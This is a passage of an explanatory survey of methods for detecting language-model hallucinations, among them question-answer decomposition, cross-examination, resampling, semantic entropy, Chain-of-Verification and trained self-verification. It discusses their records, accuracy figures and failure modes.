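| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| MiniCheck | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| TrueTeacher | 68.9% | 71.7% | 57.8% |

TrueTeacher's last figure partly reflects the choice of threshold. The model ranked the pairs from the search answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 80.5%, but the researchers used a threshold of 0.5 for every model that returned a probability.

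These figures also leave out errors caused by bad question-answer pairs, because the annotator had already removed those pairs from the benchmark. A fully automatic detector would have to check every pair the parser generated.

The researchers then had a small model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrite the pairs as statements, so that "Who ate something? John" became "John ate something". With statements instead of pairs, Gemma 2 9B's balanced accuracy fell by 6.3 points on the summaries, 3.3 on the biographies and 3.7 on the search answers. Cattan and colleagues suggest that the pairs help because they separate the event from the detail in question. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the small model introduced mistakes when it rewrote the pairs.

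GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models could check the same pairs. In a more recent study of localization, *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had people annotate over 1,000 examples and asked four large models to find the unsupported content. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.67. This suggests that localization was still hard in 2025, but it doesn't show whether models have become better at checking pairs, because the task and the measure both differ from those in Cattan and colleagues' test.

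### Pairs that misstate the sentence

A parser can produce a question-answer pair that the sentence does not express. In one summary in the dataset, police arrested a man after someone was found dead at a house in Cambridgeshire. The parser produced "Where was someone arrested? At a house in Cambridgeshire", but the house is where the body was found, and the summary doesn't give the location of the arrest. If the article doesn't give it either, the detector will flag a claim that isn't in the summary. Other bad pairs are easier to spot, such as "Where did someone militantise?", which the parser derived from the word "militants". Removing bad pairs by hand takes under an hour for 500 pairs.

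The parser also misses some pairs, so errors in the information those pairs would have covered go unnoticed. Measured against human annotations, its F1 score for finding arguments was 75.9 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, used it to create training data in Hebrew, Russian and French, and traced most of the errors in those data to the English parser rather than to the translation. They also prompted GPT-4o to write the pairs directly, and it found answers about as well as their much smaller trained models but wrote worse questions. A general model is therefore not automatically a better parser, though this result is for GPT-4o and may not hold for other models.

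Reading all the pairs takes time. Cattan and colleagues' texts produced 6.3 pairs per sentence on average, against 4.1 FActScore claims. Finer splitting makes the list longer still. Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues (2025), in *QA-Noun*, add questions about nouns, so that "the team's 30-acre practice camp" yields "What is the size of the camp? 30-acre". On 1,000 sentences, they compared the combined pairs with FActScore claims:

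| Average per sentence | Pairs | FActScore claims |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Left after removing repeats | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Of these, supported by the original sentence | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The paper describes the last row as "over 150% more" units than FActScore, but 4.8 is about 1.5 times 3.1, or about 55% more. The number of pairs lost matters more to a reviewer. About half of all the pairs were repeats, such as "Whose role?" and "Who played something?", both with the answer "Father Tompkins". A third of the rest did not follow from their source sentence, whereas nearly all of the claims did. GPT-4o wrote the claims and a much smaller model wrote the noun pairs, so better parsing might narrow that gap.

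### What separate pairs lose

A sentence can be false even when all its question-answer pairs are true, and a perfect parser would not fix this. Cattan and colleagues' instructions to the models include an example in which Real Madrid beats PSG in the Champions League final. "Who won something? PSG" is unsupported, but "What did someone win? The UEFA Champions League" is supported because someone did win it.

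Now suppose that the article also says that PSG won the French league. Both pairs are then supported, and the false summary "PSG won the Champions League" gets a perfect score. The summary is about one event:

$$\exists e\,\big(\text{Winning}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, \text{PSG}) \land \text{Theme}(e, \text{Champions League})\big)$$

The two pairs, checked separately, establish something weaker:

$$\exists e\,\big(\text{Winning}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, \text{PSG})\big) \;\land\; \exists e'\,\big(\text{Winning}(e') \land \text{Theme}(e', \text{Champions League})\big)$$

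The second formula doesn't require *e* and *e′* to be the same event. The human annotators could notice the mismatch because they saw the summary and all of a predicate's pairs together, but a model that receives one pair at a time can't. Checking the atomic claim "PSG won the Champions League" would reveal the error because the claim keeps the two parts together. Removing details from the questions stops errors from spreading, but it also removes the links between the details.

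Cattan and colleagues discuss a similar loss of information about how events relate. "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" yield the same question-answer pairs, though they reverse cause and effect. *QASem Parsing* includes questions about these relations, which could help, but QASemConsistency does not use them.

Some pairs are also still too large. If an article mentions John's red car and the summary says that his blue car was damaged, the detector flags the whole pair "What was damaged? John's blue car", although only the color is wrong. *QA-Adj* (Pesahov, Klein and Dagan) extends the format to adjectives, which would allow a separate pair for the color. Cattan and colleagues leave such extensions until better parsers exist.

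Peisakhovsky and colleagues argue that existing formats limit which errors a detector can express, and instead have models describe each error in free text. A model can then report that the summary credits PSG with the trophy Real Madrid won, which it couldn't do with a single question-answer pair. But free-text descriptions don't come with a fixed list of items, so a reviewer can't see which parts of the text the model checked and found correct.

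A list of pairs does show this, and it also shows how the score was produced, since changing the label on one pair changes the share of supported pairs. But it provides less evidence than a QAGS record, which gives the article's answer next to the summary's. A QASemConsistency record only marks "from measles" as unsupported, so the reviewer has to check the article to find that it leaves the cause of death open. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents a detector that supplies this evidence for answers based on retrieved documents. It splits an answer into self-contained claims, links each claim to the sentence it came from, and returns the verdict with the relevant evidence from the documents.

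## Questioning a model when there is no source to check

People often ask a chatbot a question without giving it a document. Detection then has to be closed-book, meaning that the detector has no source to compare the answer with. Four well-known methods instead look for disagreement among the model's own statements. In all four, "hallucination" means content that is false about the world.

The methods share the premise that a model will answer related questions inconsistently if it has made up a claim. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens and picking one, usually with some randomness. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, give the example of a text that begins "Lionel Messi is a". The training data mention Messi so often that "footballer" gets a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and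 a second attempt may well produce a different one.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that sometimes correctly gives the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes gives it as KRAS G12D. They call a claim a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

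### A second model as examiner

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrow cross-examination from the courtroom. One model, the examiner, questions the model that made the claim, the examinee. The same model can play both roles, with different instructions for each.

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for at most five turns.
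3. The examiner rules that the claim is correct or incorrect, and "incorrect" is the flag.

In the paper's example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, and whether Hera or any other gods are connected with marriage. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and calls Hera the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rules the claim incorrect.

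This is probably the easiest of the four records to read, because it is a short interview, typically six or seven questions long, and ends in a ruling. It gives a reviewer a rival answer to look up, Hymenaeus. She can also dispute the ruling, since the same interview links Hera with marriage and the claim may just be loosely worded.

The examiner is a language model that reads the interview answers and then decides whether to accept or reject the claim. No fixed rule determines when contradictions lead to a flag. In 9% to 15% of examinations, the examiner did neither, and the researchers counted these claims as rejected. A flag on one of these claims means only that the examination was inconclusive, even if the interview seems to contain a reason for rejecting it.

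Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. With GPT-3 in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 71% to 78% of the false claims, and 79% to 83% of the claims it flagged were false. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18% to 23% of the false claims.

The paper attributes much of its method's success to the follow-up questions. On one dataset, the F1 score was 78.0 with them and 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 came from a majority vote over repeated examinations, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored only 68.5. Repeating the examination may therefore have helped more than the follow-up questions did.

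### Comparing a response with other responses

SelfCheckGPT has no examiner. It asks the model for the same text again and compares the versions. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them, and one of these leaves a question-answer record. It reuses their multiple-choice method MQAG, with the model's other responses in place of a source:

1. The model writes a response, and then 20 more responses to the same prompt with more randomness.
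2. Each sentence of the original response yields multiple-choice questions, as in MQAG.
3. An answering model chooses an option after reading the original response, and chooses again after reading each of the other 20.
4. The score for a question is the share of the 20 responses that led to a different option. The score for a sentence is the average over its questions.

Suppose that the original response says a composer studied in Vienna. If five of the other responses lead to "Vienna" and 15 lead to another option, the question scores 15/20, or 0.75. If a second question about the same sentence scores 0.25, the sentence scores 0.5. (The version in the experiments used a more complicated formula that also allows for questions a response cannot answer.)

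A reviewer can see from this record which detail changes between responses. She cannot always see what it changes to because, as with MQAG, the options may leave out the conflicting answer (such as "Prague").

For the experiments, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences and found something inaccurate in 73% of them. The main measure averages precision across thresholds, so scoring sentences at random would get about 73.

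| How SelfCheckGPT compares the responses | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks a language model whether each response supports the sentence | 93.4 |
| Uses an entailment model to look for contradictions | 92.5 |
| Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest in the responses | 85.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions and answers | 84.3 |
| Measures the similarity of sentences (BERTScore) | 82.0 |

The variant with the question-answer record did slightly worse than counting words. Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 responses with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the question-answering score stayed at 84.2. This suggests that the variant was limited by how it wrote and answered questions rather than by the lack of a source, although one paragraph cannot be used to check every sentence in a longer passage. The best variant leaves only a list of yes and no answers for each sentence,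 so a reviewer would have to read the 20 responses to find out what they disagree about.

### Recovering the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) checks an answer by having a model guess the question from it. If a model answers a question about one film with the cast of another, a model that sees only the cast list will probably guess that the question was about the other film.

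The method starts with a prompt containing a few example questions and answers, followed by the real question. After the model answers, the method reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and adds the new answer at the end. A model then writes the question that seems to match the new answer. It does this five times, with more randomness each time.

To compare the five reconstructed questions with the original, the method converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

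$$C(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when they diverge. The detector averages the five similarities and flags the answer if the average is below 0.91. For example, similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80 average 0.89, so the detector flags the answer. Yehuda and colleagues chose the threshold using a separate collection of similar and dissimilar questions, so they did not tune it to the hallucinations in their tests.

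The trace consists of five reconstructed questions to compare with the original. It can show that a cast list does not fit *Jumanji*, but not which names are wrong. Yehuda and colleagues found that the method misses small errors for the same reason. If the cast is right except for one extra actor, the model still recovers the correct film, so the method does not flag the answer. The method can also flag a true answer that fits several questions, because the reconstructed questions will then differ from the original.

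The tests covered film casts, book authors and publication dates, and capital cities. The study counted a generated cast list as a hallucination unless at least 80% of the distinct names across the real and generated lists appeared in both. By this standard, Llama 2 7B hallucinated 87% of the film casts. An incomplete list could therefore count as a hallucination even if every name in it was right.

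On these casts, InterrogateLLM reached an AUROC of 0.874 and a balanced accuracy of 81.3% when three different models reconstructed the questions. The best SelfCheckGPT variant reached 0.820 and 63.4%. The methods are much closer in AUROC, so a badly placed threshold probably explains much of SelfCheckGPT's low balanced accuracy.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Farquhar and colleagues' measure is called semantic entropy. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Computing it over the exact wording of answers would make a model look uncertain when it had only said "Paris" in one answer and "It's Paris" in another. The method therefore samples ten answers and groups them by meaning first. Two answers belong in the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy of a question *x* is then

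$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i|x)\,\log P(C_i|x)$$

Here |*C*| is the number of clusters and *P*(*C*ᵢ|*x*) is the probability of cluster *i*. The standard version calculates this probability from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the cluster. The discrete version uses the cluster's share of the answers instead, for models whose answer probabilities are unavailable.

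Suppose that ten answers fall into clusters of six, three and one. With natural logarithms, the discrete version gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten answers with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

The entropy score is the same whichever cluster contains the answer the user saw. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* explains the method with a chatbot that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris three times and in Rome once, and suggests that the method could pick out "Rome" as the outlier. A person reading the clusters can do that, but the entropy is about 0.56 whether the chatbot told the user Paris or Rome, so a flag based on it is a warning about the question rather than about either answer.

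Longer texts need more steps, because a model that rewrites a biography may discuss the person's family one time and profession the next. The two versions would differ without disagreeing about anything. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use questions to keep each comparison on one point:

1. A language model splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer.
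3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The method clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average over its questions.

With only four items to cluster, the discrete version can give just five different scores per question:

| Sizes of the clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 |
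| 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

If a claim has two questions, one whose answers all agree and one whose answers form clusters of two, one and one, its score is (0 + 1.04) / 2, or 0.52. The claim's record contains the questions and the competing answers, grouped by meaning. Unlike InterrogateLLM, it gives a reviewer a specific claim to check and some idea of what else might be true.

The method can group answers incorrectly, but a reader can often see when it has. In one example, a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in another. The method put these answers in separate clusters and predicted a confabulation, although they are compatible.

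On questions with sentence-length answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The researchers also tested it on longer texts, using 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. There, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but 150 claims are a small sample.

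### When the model repeats its error

The main weakness of all four methods is that they can miss a false answer if the model gives it every time. Ten false answers with the same meaning form one cluster, so their semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten true ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover errors a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

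Cross-examination has the same problem. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a model generates the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices. In response to the examiner's question about the number of vertices, the examinee again gives eight and adds that three edges meet at each one. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. The examinee's answer describes a cube, but it is consistent with the original false claim.

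Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other wrong answer. They suggest that a model may have learned many false facts that agree with one another, so the examiner has no contradiction to find.

Yehuda and colleagues noticed that the extra responses in SelfCheckGPT often repeated the original mistake, which made the false answer look well supported. Their own method sometimes failed similarly, because the model that had invented an answer could also recover the original question from it. Adding other models reduced this problem, presumably because they did not all share the false association. This would help less with a misconception common in all the models' training data.

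A reviewer should therefore interpret agreement and disagreement differently. If two answers really contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and she knows which claims to check. But six answers that agree all come from one model and may rest on the same mistake, so they can easily seem like stronger evidence than they are.

### A test with confident errors

The four methods became known through tests on older models such as GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy a more recent and much harder test. Its Scientist QA dataset has 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out, and the model has to choose between the two names. In the paper's example, the question describes a physicist who did not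 formulate special relativity and offers Fermi and Einstein as answers. A model may still pick Einstein because his name is so strongly associated with relativity.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered the questions, and the researchers tested how well different detectors separated its wrong answers from its right ones. Some detectors also received the scientists' full profiles after the model had answered, including MiniCheck, the trained support checker that Cattan and colleagues used on question-answer pairs. MiniCheck's contrastive version compares the two candidates with each other. The table gives AUROCs, and the last column covers only the questions for which the model had the relevant facts about both candidates.

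| Detector | Sees the profiles | All questions | Facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| MiniCheck | Yes | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Yes | 0.987 | 0.926 |

An AUROC of 0.528 is hardly better than guessing. Hu and colleagues explain that the model often gave its wrong answers with confidence, so asking again produced little disagreement.

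The researchers also warn against treating the table as a fair comparison, because MiniCheck had information that the other detectors lacked. The profiles make the answers almost obvious. When the researchers put them in the prompt for larger models from four developers, six of the eight model settings made no mistakes. The 0.987 is therefore best read as a measure of how much a good source helps.

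The low figures also don't show how well SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy would do on ordinary questions in 2026. Hu and colleagues built the dataset to provoke errors in which a model follows a strong association instead of the decisive fact, and resampling is worst at catching errors of this kind. The answers are also single names, so the results are weak evidence about the long-text version of semantic entropy.

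Another result from the same study is more encouraging for methods that use *different* questions. Hu and colleagues also asked the larger models separately about the decisive fact, once for each candidate. For 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and its settings, the model answered both separate questions correctly. A model might pick Einstein and still answer, when asked directly, that Einstein formulated special relativity. The direct question would expose this contradiction even if resampling the original question returned "Einstein" ten times.

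The examiner in LM vs LM is supposed to do this, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking final answers against separately obtained facts. But they did not test cross-examination as a detector. They also based their separate questions on the decisive fact, which an examiner would have to identify on its own.

### Could training make errors more consistent?

A made-up claim can stop being arbitrary if training reinforces it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied models trained to reason before they answer. This training rewards a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning before it. For example, a model may write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract that, and still correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the false statement.

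Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on factual questions. They collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers, turned them into multiple-choice questions, and tested the models at several points in training. After the models had produced and been rewarded for a false statement, they chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

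Whether the model had retracted the statement made almost no difference. When "None of the above" was an option, the models also became less likely to choose it, by 7.23 points on average.

Consistency checks could miss a false claim that began as a random guess but became the model's regular answer. Repeated questions would then produce less disagreement, and the record would look more reliable. This is an inference, because Atmakuru and Goyal did not test any hallucination detectors. Their main measure was multiple choice, and they caution that a model that picks a false option will not necessarily write it unprompted, although they did find that the false statements became more probable as free text. An average increase of about five points would not by itself make most errors consistent, but it does mean developers cannot assume that a detector tuned on one version of a model will work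 as well after further training.

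## Models that write and answer their own verification questions

The methods in the previous section question a model to flag its claims. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) proposed Chain-of-Verification in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In this method, the model questions its own draft and then rewrites it. In all the studies in this section, a hallucination is content that is false about the world.

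### Draft, question, answer, revise

Chain-of-Verification uses one model throughout, with different instructions for each of four steps:

1. The model drafts a response to the user's query.
2. It reads the query and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's factual claims.
3. It answers the questions, so that the answers can be compared with the draft.
4. It writes a revised response from the draft, the questions and the answers.

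In the paper's main example, a user asks for politicians who were born in New York. The draft includes these three:

| Name in the draft | Verification question | Model's answer | Revised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Where was Hillary Clinton born? | Chicago, Illinois | Left out |
| Donald Trump | Where was Donald Trump born? | Queens, New York City | Kept |
| Michael Bloomberg | Where was Michael Bloomberg born? | Boston, Massachusetts | Left out |

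A model can produce a wrong list but give the right birthplaces because a short question about one person is easier than a request for a whole list. On list questions of this kind, only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B gave were right. When asked a separate question about each name, it answered about 70% of those questions correctly.

The wording of the question matters too. ChatGPT correctly answered "Washington" when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born. But it answered yes when asked whether he was born in Boston, and then named a hospital in Washington. In a test on harder lists, 22% of the names in the revised lists were right with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions.

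### Answering without seeing the draft

A language model chooses each token on the basis of all the text in front of it. If that text includes a draft that lists Clinton among the New Yorkers, the model is more likely to repeat the mistake, and its answer will then seem to confirm the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions of the method, which differ in what the model sees:

- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in view.
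- **Two-step:** the model writes the questions first, then answers them from a prompt that leaves out the draft.
- **Factored:** the model answers each question in a separate prompt, so it sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
- **Factor and revise:** after the factored answers, the model compares each fact in the draft with the matching answer and labels it consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

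The table gives the share of correct names in the lists and the share of supported claims in biographies, measured with FActScore.

| Version | Lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 17% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in both tests, but on the biographies the explicit comparison added more (7.7 points) than hiding the draft did (2.9 points). All these results come from Llama 65B, an early 2023 model that was not trained to follow instructions, so they are a poor guide to what current models would gain.

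### Removing errors and flagging them

A revised text with fewer errors doesn't establish that the method flags errors accurately. The list test had 56 questions, and the averages in the paper imply roughly these totals:

| | Correct names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 33 | 165 |
| Two-step | 21 | 38 |

The share of correct names doubled, but about a third of the correct names disappeared. If every missing name counted as a flag, 127 of 139 flags would be right, a precision of 91%. Since 83% of the original names were wrong, deleting names at random would have reached about 83%. The 91% is a rough reconstruction, because a revised list can contain new names and the paper doesn't report which ones the model removed.

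The biographies lost less of their supported content. By a similar calculation, the factor-and-revise version cut unsupported claims from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported claims fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

The labels in the factor-and-revise version fully count as flags, but Dhuliawala and colleagues did not measure how often they were right. One of their examples would be a false alarm. A draft says that a war followed the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" gets the answer 1836, and the paper says that the model should detect an inconsistency. But the question is about a different event, and both dates are correct, since Texas left Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845. A reader could spot the mistake in the record of questions and answers, but couldn't tell from the revised text alone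 that a true statement had been removed.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a loop of checking and correcting sharply reduced errors, even though fewer than half of the claims the verifier rejected were real hallucinations.

### Training a model to check its own answers

Chain-of-Verification needs several prompts for every response. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead train a model to do the checking while it writes. With their method, VeriFY, the model goes through five stages:

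1. It gives an initial answer.
2. It writes a verification question about the same fact.
3. It answers that question.
4. It answers the original question again, taking the previous stage into account.
5. It judges whether the initial and renewed answers agree.

If they agree, the model gives its answer to the user. Otherwise it says that it doesn't know.

In one training example, the question is who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower. The verification question asks which leader held office in the year the comic strip first appeared, and the model says Truman. Its renewed answer is also Truman, which is correct, but the model declines to answer because the rule only tests whether the initial and renewed answers agree.

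The training data came from the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. The model being trained produced all the answers. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the verification questions and judged whether the answers agreed, and its prompts for both tasks included the correct answer. The researchers kept a trace only if the initial answer was right and the answers agreed, or if it was wrong and they disagreed. The training data therefore had no examples in which the model repeated a mistake consistently or in which a correct answer failed the check. Both can happen in use, and the methods in the previous section also miss the first kind of error.

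Training on these traces could reinforce the false answers in them, much as Atmakuru and Goyal found with reasoning. VeriFY avoids this by leaving the false stages out of what the model learns to write. In the version called minimal masking, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{j}(1 - H_j)\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\log p(w_{ji} \mid q, c_{ji})$$

Here *H*ⱼ is 1 if stage *j* of the trace contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't, so a false stage adds nothing to the total. The inner sum runs over the *n*ⱼ tokens in the stage, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to token *w*ⱼᵢ given the question *q* and *c*ⱼᵢ, everything before that token in the trace. In the *Peanuts* trace, the stage with Eisenhower drops out of the sum, but it remains in the context when the model is trained on later stages. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to the last false stage.

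Altinisik and colleagues compared VeriFY with two alternatives. Knowledge probing trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously answered wrongly. Resampling has the model answer several more times and decline if fewer than half of the new answers support the first. The table gives percentages of all test questions for two of the eight models, with VeriFY using span masking. The last column shows the percentage that the original model answered correctly and the new version declines.

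| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| | Resampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original model | 55.5 | 40.5 | |
| | Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| | Resampling | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 |
| | VeriFY | 52.2 | 19.1 | 5.8 |

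Across all eight models, VeriFY with span masking reduced wrong answers by 34% to 76% and lost correct answers on 4.5% to 9.2% of the questions. On Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY was barely better than resampling, though it doesn't need to generate repeated answers. Resampling did very badly on the small Qwen model, and the researchers report that small models often failed to compare answers reliably.

A refusal is the closest thing VeriFY has to a flag, so these figures are better evidence about flagging than the Chain-of-Verification results. After training, Gemma 2 9B declined 15.3% of the questions, and the original model had answered some of these correctly (4.5% of all questions). By this measure, about three in ten refusals were false alarms. The check also missed many wrong answers on unfamiliar material. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, about 46% of the answers that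 the trained model still gave were wrong.

When the researchers built the training traces, the model answered each verification question in a separate prompt that left out its initial answer. The trained model writes all the stages as one continuous text, so its initial answer is in its context when it answers the questions, as in the joint version of Chain-of-Verification. The study doesn't test how much this difference matters.

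Traces from another model family worked badly. After training on traces from Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of the questions. Both sets of traces use the same written procedure, so the model must have to learn more than how to follow it. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently internally.

### When the model does not know the answer

Questions like these can only bring out facts the model has learned. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested Chain-of-Verification on facts that models often lack. They gave 528 prompts about compounds and crystals, many of them rare or only recently reported, to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models had no tools during Chain-of-Verification. The table gives the share of definite answers that were wrong.

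| Property | No verification | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space group (a crystal's symmetry) | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The last figure comes from a second scoring, because about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers for formation energy used a minus sign that the scoring program misread. Simply asking the models to criticize and revise their answers made the formation energy results worse, because the models changed 55 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 35 wrong ones.

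Polat and colleagues explain that a model cannot supply a reference value it lacks. The list questions from 2023 were different, since Llama had learned many of the birthplaces but failed to use them. A request for a compound's formula is also a short question about one fact, so splitting it up probably doesn't make it easier.

This is a better explanation of why the models could not correct their errors than of why they would fail to detect them. On the rarer compounds, a detector that compared eight answers from the same model caught 86% of the wrong formulas. The answers varied because the model lacked the right formula. Across all compounds, though, only 40% of the formulas the detector flagged were wrong. For Chain-of-Verification, the study reports errors only in the final answers, so the verification questions may have exposed more mistakes than the models corrected.

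The results were very different with a source to consult. A program extracted each checkable claim and compared it with databases such as PubChem. If a claim didn't match, the program gave the model the reference value and had it answer again. The error rate for formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Most of the improvement came from the two models with the most errors, Qwen3-235B (46% to 1%) and DeepSeek v4 Pro (20% to 2%).

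Polat and colleagues express the error rate after correction as

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,\phi\rho$$

Here *e*₀ is the original error rate, *r*_d the share of wrong answers that the program flags, and *r*_p the share of those that the model then corrects. *φ* is the share of correct answers that the program flags, and *ρ* is the share of those that the model then gets wrong. For formulas, the program flagged 82% of the errors and the model corrected 97% of those. The second term was negligible, so the predicted error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%.

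The equation also shows how a detector with many false alarms can still improve a text, because a false alarm adds an error only if the model abandons its correct answer. When the researchers ran the program on the original answers, just 51% of its flags on formulas were right.

For formation energy, the program caught only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. Adding a check based on resampling raised the share of errors caught to about 95% in cases where the program could extract the values, but did not make the answers more accurate. The check also flagged most of the correct values and could not supply a reference value. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

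### Learning to plan a check

A detector with tools still needs a plan for what to look up. In *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train small models to make that plan for each response. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, their system, LEAP, can use a search engine, a calculator and other tools, and it gives a verdict instead of a revised text.

First, GPT-4o mini tries out plans for checking many responses. It writes notes on the failures and uses them to make later plans. Models with about 8 billion parameters then learn from the runs that reached the right verdict efficiently. In use, a component called the critic scores each plan before the system calls any tools. If the score is too low, the system revises the plan.

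Because LEAP produces flags, Bao and colleagues could measure their accuracy directly. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Test set | Hallucinated responses flagged | Sound responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.9% | 51.2% |
| XTRUST | 80.7% | 50.9% |

On two of the three sets, LEAP flagged almost half of the responses without hallucinations. On MMLU-Pro, HaluAgent, a trained detector with a fixed procedure, passed more of these responses than LEAP did (59.1%) but caught only 51.0% of the hallucinated ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 55%, against about 69% for LEAP. Planning seems to have helped, but it also came with a stronger tendency to flag responses. LEAP took 18.5 seconds on average to check a response, and HaluAgent took 12.3.

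### Where the answers come from

The records from Chain-of-Verification and VeriFY show which claims the model questioned, how it answered, and which claims it never asked about, but not where the answers came from. "Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago" comes from the same training as the wrong list, though it reads like something the model looked up. Chain-of-Verification's revision prompt obscures this further by introducing the model's own answers with the words "From another source", so a reader who took this literally would count two sources where there is only one.

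Altinisik and colleagues tried a type of question that asks, for example, where to find an official source confirming that Toronto is the capital of Canada. The model answers this from memory too, so the record could name an encyclopedia without anyone having checked it.

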